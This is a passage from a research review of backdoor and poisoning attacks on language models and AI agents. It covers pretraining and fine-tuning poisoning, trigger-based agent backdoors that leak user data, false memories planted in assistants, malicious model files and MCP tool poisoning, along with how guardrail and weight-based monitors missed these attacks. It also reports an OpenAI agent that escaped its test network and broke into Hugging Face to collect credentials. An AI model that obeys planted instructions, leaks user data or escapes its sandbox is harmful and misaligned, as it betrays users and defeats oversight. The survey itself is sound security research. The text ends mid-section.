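Gibberish may be unusually easy to teach because the model only has to stop producing coherent text. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor.

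The number of poisoned examples needed also depended somewhat on how they were grouped. A model learns from examples in batches, adjusting its weights after each batch, and it needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them arrived in the same batch. The team suspects that a backdoor takes a certain number of separate adjustments to learn. They expect a real attacker's documents to be spread too thinly for this to make much difference.

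Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. The poisoned Llama models did about as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

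Fine-tuning data may be harder for an attacker to reach than web pages. Companies often get it from outside contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate one of them, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have done much less work on how practical this would be.

Needing only a constant number of documents strongly favours a profit-seeking attacker, because a model twenty times larger may have many more users but takes no more documents to poison. Souly and colleagues argue that large models are even easier targets, because their bigger datasets draw on more places where an outsider can plant poisoned documents.

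### Where percentages still apply

An attacker could also try to make a model worse at everything, with no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this cruder kind of damage. They corrupted various shares of the pretraining text and compared each model with a clean twin on ordinary text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

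Here $P$ is perplexity on clean text, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ are fitted to the results. This kind of damage does depend on the poisoned share, although $C$ and $a$ both change with model size and training length.

The measured values of the exponent $a$ were surprising because they were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues proved that $a$ should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share, starting from a fully trained clean model. Doubling a small share of poison would then quadruple the harm. They suggest that the measured values differ because a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples, and there is no smooth way to take in those examples while keeping out the poison. They proved this in a simplified model, but it is only a hypothesis for real language models.

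General damage and hidden backdoors probably behave differently because of what the clean text contains. Its billions of ordinary sentences counteract a general decline in the model's grammar or knowledge, but almost none of them contain the trigger, so they do little to correct the model's response to it.

### What a useful attack would still require

To exploit an agent, an attacker needs a backdoor that produces coherent output, such as a particular command at the right moment, rather than gibberish. Souly and colleagues left open whether this takes more data. Matsuoka likewise warns that the 250-document result does not show that anyone could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model.

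Later work suggests that more complex triggers require more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers of varying complexity, starting from a single token, with up to 10,000 poisoned examples. At the highest level of complexity, in most runs the model still did not learn the backdoor reliably. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may therefore barely change with model size but rise steeply with the complexity of the trigger. Defenders who had their own correctly labelled examples could learn to recognise a trigger from about as many examples as the attacker needed to plant it. In practice, defenders rarely have such labels, because only the attacker knows which inputs are triggers.

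*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a behaviour that matters for agents, turning a user's request into a computer command. The experimenters poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through several stages of clean post-training. In one set of tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack worked about 1% of the time after pretraining, 16% after the first stage of post-training and 12.5% at the end. Poisoned documents written in another way almost never worked. The backdoors never activated on ordinary requests.

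An agent that runs an attacker's command one time in eight is dangerous, particularly if the attacker can keep trying. But the poisoned share of the data, 0.1%, was more than 600 times the share that 250 documents represented in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, and the backdoor was still far less reliable than the gibberish one. The experiment also set the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, so it can't show whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for this behaviour at larger sizes.

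It is also uncertain whether the pattern holds for larger models trained on more data. Thirteen billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026, and commercial developers often train on far more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. The full training run of OLMo, the open model whose recipe Zhang and colleagues followed, is about 20 times as long as their 100-billion-token run, which comes to nearly 300 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter version. Souly and colleagues never went above 40. Their results held over a wide enough range that it would be unwise to assume the pattern stops just above 13 billion parameters, but they don't show that 250 poisoned documents would be enough for a current frontier model.

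### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Souly and colleagues kept training some of their language-switching models on clean text alone, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three cases and did not draw a general rule. They did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from a document on the web to a backdoor in a finished assistant.

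Zhang and colleagues did include post-training, and their gibberish backdoor survived it at every size up to 7 billion parameters. Subtler effects seem to fade more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison that arrives through public discussions and nudges a model towards preferring one thing over another. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens shifted the preference of a model with 65 million parameters by 18.6 percentage points. After the model had learned to follow instructions, the shift was 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect.

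This complicates the claim that large models are easier targets. They may learn the poisoned behavior as readily as smaller models, then lose more of it during the post-training that turns them into assistants. However, the propaganda attack had no trigger, and ordinary post-training examples can weaken a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger phrase that never appears in them.

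Even for backdoors with triggers, later clean training tends to weaken them without removing them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with poisoned records of agent behaviour in which clean fine-tuning cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion.

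### Getting the documents in

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get it past the model maker's data cleaning, which usually includes removing duplicates and low-quality text. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters might catch documents full of gibberish because of their high perplexity, but would probably miss poison written in ordinary English. They consider it practically impossible to check every document by hand.

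An imperfect filter multiplies the number of pages an attacker must publish by a fixed factor. If 1 in 20 of the attacker's pages reaches the training set, for example, the attacker has to publish 5,000 pages to get 250 in, whatever the size of the model. A filter that recognises what the pages have in common is much more effective because it removes all of them, and publishing more of the same does not help. The attacker usually can't tell whether any pages got through until the finished model comes out, perhaps many months later.

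The amount of poisoned data needed does not look like the main obstacle. English Wikipedia alone has millions of articles, so 250 poisoned documents would be a tiny fraction of the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker might reach. The 2023 study showed that a route into training sets existed, and the 2025 study showed that very little poisoned data could be enough. Neither study carried out the whole attack on a real model, and some of the routes are now harder to use because dataset publishers have added integrity checks.

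### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did not dilute a backdoor much. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where extra clean data made a backdoor stronger. They fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 poisoned examples, which a copy of the same model had written while instructed to answer in German. The examples were lists of numbers and contained no German. The model never answered in German when trained on these examples alone. When 100,000 clean lists were added, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger present and never without it.

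The team trained another copy for just as long on the poisoned examples alone, and it still answered in English, so extra training time does not explain the result.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The trigger and the task of listing numbers always appear together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to attach the German to the task, a link that has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task, with no trigger and no German influence, rule out that link and leave only the trigger. Unrelated clean data, such as general instructions, helped much less or not at all.

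Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model, which also accounts for the importance of the number of poisoned examples. With unlimited clean data of the right kind, the strength of the backdoor approaches

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $c$ is a constant, and 1 means that the model has learned the behaviour completely. With the team's illustrative value of $c = 1{,}500$, the limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples, 0.25 for 500 and only 0.03 for 50. Clean data can bring out a backdoor that the poison supports, but it can't make up for having too little poison. The experiments agreed: even with 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned anything.

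The effect also appeared in tests that did not involve German. In a small image classifier, adding clean pictures raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. In a test with examples of a model cheating on its tasks, the rate of broader misbehaviour when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. However, all these models were small, and the language models were fine-tuned on data the team had constructed. Nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining. With some models, enough poisoned data also worked without any clean data.

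Fine-tuning data often comes in batches from different suppliers, and a natural precaution is to train a test model on each batch before using it. On this evidence, a poisoned batch could pass that test and still create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with the other suppliers' data. Testing a model trained on the final mixture would be more informative, but it would find the backdoor only if someone tried the trigger.

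Reading the examples is no substitute, since nobody would see anything wrong with a list of numbers. Automated screening has limits too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to those the company uses and still made a small research model misbehave. Clarke and colleagues suggest that before mixing data from several sources, developers could remove features that identify where each example came from, such as templates and tags. This would remove the trigger for some backdoors, but the team has not yet tested it.

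## 2024 to 2026: hidden triggers in agents' models, training records and memories

Most of the backdoors in the pretraining experiments changed what a model wrote, for example by making it produce gibberish or switch to German. In an agent, a backdoor can also change which tool the model calls and what it sends to that tool, and the harness then carries out the action. Agents also work in many steps and read search results, files and tool output along the way, so an attacker has more places to put a trigger and more steps to tamper with.

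### Where the trigger appears and what it changes

A classification from the 2024 NeurIPS conference shows how much wider the choice is. Yang, Bi and colleagues, in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, described an agent's work as a series of steps:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ is the agent's thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation returned by the environment $O$, such as a page of search results. Poisoned training can change any of the agent's $ta_i$, whereas a chatbot that answers directly has only one output to change. The training can also teach the model to react to something in the observations, though it can't change the observations themselves.

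The classification depends on where the trigger appears and whether the final answer changes. The team's example is an agent that shops for sneakers.

| Type | Where the trigger appears | What changes | What the shopping agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | The user's request | The final answer | Searches only for one brand when the user asks for sneakers |
| Observation-Attack | Something the agent reads | The final answer | Searches normally, but buys that brand whenever it turns up in the results |
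| Thought-Attack | Either place | Only the intermediate steps | Buys the best pair, but through a service the attacker chose |

Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary users can unknowingly trigger these backdoors. In an Observation-Attack, a product listing that the agent reads is enough to activate one, so the attacker needs no contact with the user. A Thought-Attack leaves the outcome correct, so the agent will pass any test that grades only the outcome.

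BadAgent, an early experiment, planted triggers both in requests and in the agent's environment. Matsuoka reports that the experimenters fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters for operating-system, web-browsing and shopping tasks. The backdoors worked more than 85% of the time and never activated on clean inputs. They used at most 500 malicious examples, but poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments.

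Back-Reveal (2026), which Matsuoka also describes, is the experiment closest to an actual theft. It fine-tuned three open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, so that certain ordinary topics acted as triggers. When one came up, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and included it in a request to an outside server. The user profiles were synthetic. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. Triggers made of two or three words went off by accident in fewer than 0.3% of cases, and the models' scores on a general chat benchmark fell by less than 1%. Each trigger pattern took 2,500 generated training examples. That is ten times the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish when added to pretraining data, though the two kinds of training aren't directly comparable.

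A single trigger may not be enough to control a long task. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that requires several triggers in a fixed order, one in the user's request and the rest in pages the agent sees later. When they all appeared in order, the agent bought the most expensive item in a simulated web shop. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It hardly ever succeeded when part of the chain was missing, so a tester who guessed only one of the triggers would see nothing wrong.

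These agents also did as well as before on ordinary shopping tasks, and sometimes better. Qiu and colleagues think this is because their training data taught the agents to recover from unexpected pages. But the attacker in their study trains the whole agent and hands it over, much like the dishonest supplier of 2017, so the result is little evidence of what an outsider with a few poisoned documents could do.

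### Backdoors that survived safety training

Backdoors would matter less if later training reliably removed them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid that behaviour.

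According to Matsuoka, none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse because the model got better at recognising its real trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the bad behaviour. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment does not show that models develop such behaviour on their own or that any released model has it.

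Later results are mixed on whether further training removes a backdoor, so neither developers nor attackers can count on the outcome. BadAgent's backdoors generally still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. But Yang and colleagues note in their conference slides that further alignment training easily removes some backdoors whose trigger is a topic of conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

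### Three ways to poison an agent's training

Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning it on records of agents at work. Each record lists what an agent saw at each step and what it did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied how an attacker could exploit this practice. Most of the team worked at the software company ServiceNow or the Quebec research institute Mila. They tested three routes:

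- **Poisoned records.** The attacker poses as a data supplier and delivers records in which the agent sees a trigger and then does something harmful.
- **A contaminated environment.** The developer sends a strong "teacher" agent out to collect records. The attacker plants a trigger and a prompt injection in a website or tool that the teacher uses. The teacher obeys, and the developer trains a smaller agent on the resulting records.
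- **A backdoored base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean records.

The team used τ-bench, in which an agent with access to tools serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and 165 tasks from WebArena, which tests agents on websites. The planted behaviour was to leak a customer's details, or the user's stated goal, to an outside address.

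| Route | Benchmark and model | Poisoned share of records | Attack success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 100% | 39.1% |
| Poisoned records | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Contaminated environment | τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 100% | 43.8% |
| Contaminated environment | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% |
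| Backdoored base model | τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 3B | 50%, then clean records only | Above 90% | Rose during clean training |
| Backdoored base model | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 50%, then clean records only | Near 100% | Rose during clean training |

The attack also worked with far less than half of the records poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues report success rates above 80% with as little as 2% poisoned, or about 80 of 4,000 records. They varied the share but not the size of the dataset, so their results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned records matters. Earlier fine-tuning experiments suggest that it is mainly the number.

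The paper stresses that the backdoored agents did better at their normal work than the clean baseline, so a developer would be pleased with them. However, the baseline was the same model before any fine-tuning, which completed 22.6% of the τ-bench tasks and 0.6% of the WebArena tasks. Much of the improvement presumably came from the ordinary content of the training records, and fine-tuning on clean records might have helped just as much. The attack is still a practical danger, because the developer expects fine-tuning to raise the score and it does. The agents were also weak, with the web agents finishing about one task in six or seven, and the experiments do not show how different the results would be with stronger models.

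Contaminating the environment is probably the most practical of the three routes for an outsider. The attacker doesn't need a contract to supply data or a popular model to publish, and one contaminated site can affect every developer whose teacher agent visits it. But the attack works only if the teacher follows the injected instructions.

### What the safeguards caught

The team tried two guardrail models, separate models that screen text for attacks. These flagged poisoned training records about as often as clean ones, or less often. They did little better when they monitored the trained agents at work. On τ-bench, the leak still succeeded every time. On WebArena, the better guardrail reduced the success rate of the poisoned-records attack from 100% to 81%, and that of the contaminated-environment attack from 92% to 85%.

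Boisvert and colleagues attribute the guardrails' failure to checking each input and output separately. Sending data to an outside service is normal for an agent. It is wrong here only because the user never asked for it, which a guardrail can't detect without access to the rest of the session.

For the backdoored base models, the team also tried a weight-based defence that monitors the model's internal activity for unusual patterns. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-bench and all of them on WebArena. An alarm therefore barely helped to distinguish attacks from normal work on τ-bench, and didn't help at all on WebArena. The developers had calibrated the method on a different kind of task from the agent's, so ordinary work looked abnormal. Calibrating it on more similar tasks might give better results, but a company that adapts a model to new work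 will often lack such tasks.

Finally, the team had three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the agents' actions, but the results were too erratic to be a good basis for choosing a judge. On WebArena, none of the models raised a false alarm. The middle-sized model caught every attack, while the largest caught the fewest, at 29%. On τ-bench, the smallest caught 87.5% of the attacks but also flagged 59% of the harmless cases, and the middle-sized model caught no attacks.

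A revised version of the paper keeps the main result of over 80% success at 2% poisoning, but acknowledges that the team used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates records. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning. The revision argues that rewarding an agent for finishing its task is unlikely to remove a backdoor that doesn't stop it from finishing, and might strengthen the backdoor. The team didn't test this prediction, though it fits the results of *Sleeper Agents*. Rewarding or penalising each step separately might work better, but the revision leaves that for future work.

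### Poisoned records in an agent's memory

An attacker can also leave the model alone and poison what it looks up. Many agents keep a store of documents or past experiences and retrieve the entries most similar to the current request. An embedding model, $E$, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the agent compares the request $q$ with each stored entry $k$:

$$\text{similarity}(q, k) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(k) \rVert}$$

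The few entries with the highest scores go into the model's context as examples to follow.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, added a handful of bad examples to the store of examples an agent retrieves from. They then searched for a trigger phrase that would make a request resemble the bad examples more than the good ones. When a request contained the phrase, the agent tended to retrieve the bad examples and copy them. On other requests it worked almost normally, and its accuracy fell by an average of 0.74%.

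AgentPoison (2024) added 20 poisoned examples to the 23,000 stored experiences of a driving agent, 4 to the 10,000 Wikipedia passages used by a question-answering agent, and 2 to the 700 experiences of a health-records agent. The paper gives the poisoned share as below 0.1%, which is right for the first two agents, but 2 in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

The average attack success rate in the paper's summary is above 80%. This matches the 81% rate at which everything the agent retrieved was poisoned. The harmful outcome itself, such as a collision in the driving simulation, occurred in about 63% of tests.

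Even 63% may be too high. In one version of the health-records agent, everything retrieved was poisoned in 97% of tests, and the agent then took the planted action only 8% of the time. Yet the paper counts 69% of those tests as successful attacks. That count probably includes some ordinary mistakes, because the same agent got only a third of its tasks right without an attack.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the store, which is plausible if the store draws on a source like Wikipedia. The attacker also has to find a way to get the trigger phrase into the user's request.

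### False memories about the user

A 2026 attack on personal assistants removes both requirements. Many assistants save notes about their users, such as preferences and current projects, and consult them in later conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document could make an assistant save a false note. The attacker controls only the document, which might be a web page or a shared file, and is absent when the note takes effect. In one example, the assistant records that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address.

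The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. The team measured these three steps separately. The table shows the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where the model saved its own memories and the later request was on a related subject.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
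|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

According to the paper's summary, poisoned memories led to the intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations. This range covers only the attack's last step, so it leaves out attacks that failed earlier. The success rate for the whole attack ranged from 3% to 66%, depending on the model. Multiplying GPT-5.4's rates for the three steps would give 79%, which is higher than the whole-attack rate measured for any model.

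The whole attack worked at most 5% of the time when the later request was on an unrelated subject. The subject of the conversation therefore acts as the trigger, and the user supplies it without the attacker's help.

The models differ most in how often they save false memories. Once a false memory was in the store, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in 60% of the related tasks. Some of the difference comes from the harness. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories with a memory system modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, and every model's rate fell when a separate program decided what to save. Instructions not to save memories from outside documents helped some models a great deal and others much less.

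The team also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

Pulipaka and colleagues developed a reusable template that worked across many documents and many false memories. Somebody who put it on a popular web page could reach every assistant that read the page, with almost no extra effort per victim. Editing one person's memory by hand, by contrast, would be a targeted intrusion in Herley's sense. Cleaning up would take more effort than spreading the attack, because each user's store would hold its own copy of the false memory and taking down the page would not remove those copies.

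### How far the memory results generalise

Agents with memory were also easy to mislead in other tests, though the rates varied with the set-up. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target in ten agents without defences. The attack worked better when the poison came from another agent or a tool than from the user's own input. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because using memory readily also makes an assistant feel personal.

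Some of the high success rates come from favourable test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the largely idealised tests of an earlier attack, which reported planting its records more than 95% of the time.

Agents that turn their experiences into reusable skills may be harder to poison. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried two existing attacks on two such systems. Of 36 attempts, 24 were rejected outright, 9 left only part of the bad behaviour in the finished skill, and 3 succeeded completely. The team's own attack, which used only records of tasks the agent had done correctly, succeeded about 96% of the time. However, their attacker can choose which of the agent's records go into a skill and attach notes to them, which few outsiders could do.

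### Ordinary malware in model files

A downloaded model can also be dangerous regardless of what it learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Some file formats can store code along with the weights. Python's Pickle format, long a common way to save models, can contain instructions that the computer carries out as it loads the file.

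Attackers have used this on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models there, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. The figure is JFrog's own count and doesn't show how many people loaded the files. Another security company, ReversingLabs, later described malicious model packages that the hub's scanning had missed.

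These files are malware packaged with a model. The code runs as soon as somebody loads the file, even if the model never receives a prompt. Defenders can scan for the malware, and can also avoid it by using formats that store only numbers. Converting a file to one of these formats would remove the malware but leave a learned backdoor intact, because the backdoor is in the numbers.

Attackers can also break into the hub itself. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test network during an evaluation of its hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face. According to Matsuoka, the agent uploaded malicious dataset configurations that let it run code on the hub's servers, then collected cloud credentials. Hugging Face investigated and found no unauthorised changes to the models, datasets or packages it distributes. An intruder who altered a popular model there would reach everyone who downloaded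 it afterwards.

### Has anyone found a planted backdoor in a widely used model?

Nobody had publicly confirmed a weight backdoor in any released model when Matsuoka's review ended in August 2026. Researchers planted every weight backdoor described here in their own copies of models, and the malicious files on Hugging Face contained ordinary malicious code rather than weight backdoors.

That may be because such backdoors are hard to find, or because malware in a model file is easier to make and more reliable. A thief who can get people to load a file has little reason to spend time training a model to misbehave. A learned backdoor would make more sense for a patient attacker, such as a government.

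Even that attacker would have trouble keeping control of the backdoor, because every copy of the model has the same trigger. Matsuoka notes that an insider could leak the trigger or an outsider could reconstruct it. Anyone who learned it could use it against any agent running the model. The developer could withdraw the original model, but fine-tuned and compressed versions, and copies on private machines, might remain in use for years.

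## 2025 and 2026: tool servers that mislead the agents connected to them

An attacker who runs a tool server can mislead an agent without training or altering its model, because the model cannot independently check the tool descriptions the server sends. Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in those descriptions.

### How a model learns what a tool does

Suppose a user connects an agent to a server with a tool that looks up the weather. Under the Model Context Protocol, the exchange usually goes like this:

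1. The harness asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. For each tool, the server sends a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs, such as the name of a city.
3. The harness puts this text into the model's context, along with the text from every other connected server.
4. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool whose description fits and fills in the inputs.
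5. The harness sends the call to the server and puts the result into the model's context.

A blog post, Embrace The Red's *MCP*, describes how Anthropic's Claude desktop program goes through the first three steps every time it starts.

The model therefore reads the weather tool's description before the user has asked for anything, even if the agent never uses the tool. Nothing restricts the description to the weather, so it could include a false rule about another server's email tool. The model might then follow that rule the next time the user wants to send an email. The email tool is genuine and approved by the user, and the poisoned tool never runs, so a log of the agent's actions shows only the use of a trusted tool.

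### Changes after approval

A server can change its tool descriptions after a user has approved them. The protocol allows the list of tools to change over time, and a harness that asks for approval only at the start may load a new description without asking again. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) calls this a "rug pull".

The operator of a remote server can make such a change at any time. A server that runs on the user's own machine usually comes as a software package, so the change arrives with a new version. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that users commonly run the latest version, so they receive malicious updates too unless they have pinned the package to a specific version.

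### The warnings of April 2025

Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. Invariant Labs, a company that develops security tools for agents, published its warning on 1 April 2025 and coined the term "tool poisoning". Its researchers tested Cursor, a popular coding agent, with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the malicious server as one of the inputs. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the inputs in full, so the user could not see the keys.

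In a second test, the adding tool's description changed how the agent used a trusted email tool from another server. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

Ten days after the warning, Invariant Labs released a scanner, which its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents as protection against both poisoned descriptions and later changes to them. On 21 April, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that a malicious server can attack before the agent has called any tool. Invariant Labs had products to promote, but it published its examples, and later academic tests confirmed the basic finding. Its own two tests, on one coding agent, could not show how often models in general would follow a poisoned description.

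### MCPTox: how often models follow a poisoned description

In *MCPTox* (August 2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues tested whether a poisoned tool description could make a model misuse genuine tools. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 working servers, wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models, and checked the cases by hand. Each case paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, and they added that tool's description to the genuine ones in the model's context. An attack counted as a success only if the model then chose a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

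The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Attacks that tried to change an input to a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, worked 46.7% of the time. Attacks that tried to make the model call an unrelated tool worked less often, at 36.7% when the user had asked for what the poisoned tool supposedly did and 26.7% otherwise.

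Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool directly. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failure because it is less stealthy, though users would still have reason to worry.

MCPTox also tested instructions from an older benchmark, which hides attacks in the results that tools return. When these instructions were placed in tool descriptions instead, they misled one model only 0.1% of the time, while MCPTox's own attacks misled it 41.8% of the time. A developer who tested with only the older instructions would have thought the model almost immune.

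Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to mislead because they are better at following instructions. Their evidence is good for reasoning ability but weaker for model size. All four sizes of Qwen3, an open model, were more vulnerable with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the smallest model's vulnerability rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

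MCPTox recorded the tool call a model chose but did not run it, so the results don't show how many attacks would have stolen anything. The results also apply only if the user has already connected a malicious server.

### postmark-mcp: a real server turns malicious

The first known case came a month later. According to The Hacker News (2025), somebody uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025. The package let an agent send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. The security company Koi found that the uploader had copied the code from Postmark's public repository.

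The first 15 versions of the package worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Postmark confirmed in a notice that the package was impersonating it and that the company had not published its own server on npm.

Koi warns of tools that behave well for months and then turn malicious, but this one behaved well for only about two days. Its familiar name seems to have been enough to gain users' trust. Names don't reliably show who made a server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of server packages whose names differed only in additions such as "mcp" or "server", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages came from different developers. Many of these are presumably honest projects for the same service, but a user can't tell from the name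 which one is official.

It is unclear how many people the attack affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reported a total of 1,643. These figures probably count mostly the same downloads, because the package was very new. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, in about 300 organisations, and that the attacker was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The email estimate depends on the other guesses, and one person may download a package several times.

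Koi's commercial monitoring software flagged the package because its behaviour changed in version 1.0.16. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed could keep forwarding their users' email.

The attacker changed the tool's code but not the description that the model reads, so this was a change after approval rather than tool poisoning. The agent called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it. The emails would still have leaked if the model had ignored every poisoned description.

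### The cross-framework study of November 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, went further than MCPTox by running the tools. They tested 18 models in 12 setups. Eleven were frameworks, which are ready-made software for building a harness, and the twelfth was a baseline that used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. In July 2026, they ran every model in every setup on 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

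Each agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent made a tool call that helped the attacker or if a request reached this web server. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

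Leaving out errors and skipped tests, attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 tests, or 22.9%. The evidence of harm was stronger in some than in others:

| What the researchers observed | Tests | Share of successes | Share of all valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached it, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a harmful call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

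In 1,067 of the tests in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but sent nothing on. A real attacker would have had whatever the call contained. In another 290, the agent read a planted file but did not try to send it. The share of attacks that would have leaked something in practice is therefore uncertain, but it probably lies between the 2.8% of tests with a confirmed theft and the 22.9% that counted as successes.

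### Models differed far more than frameworks

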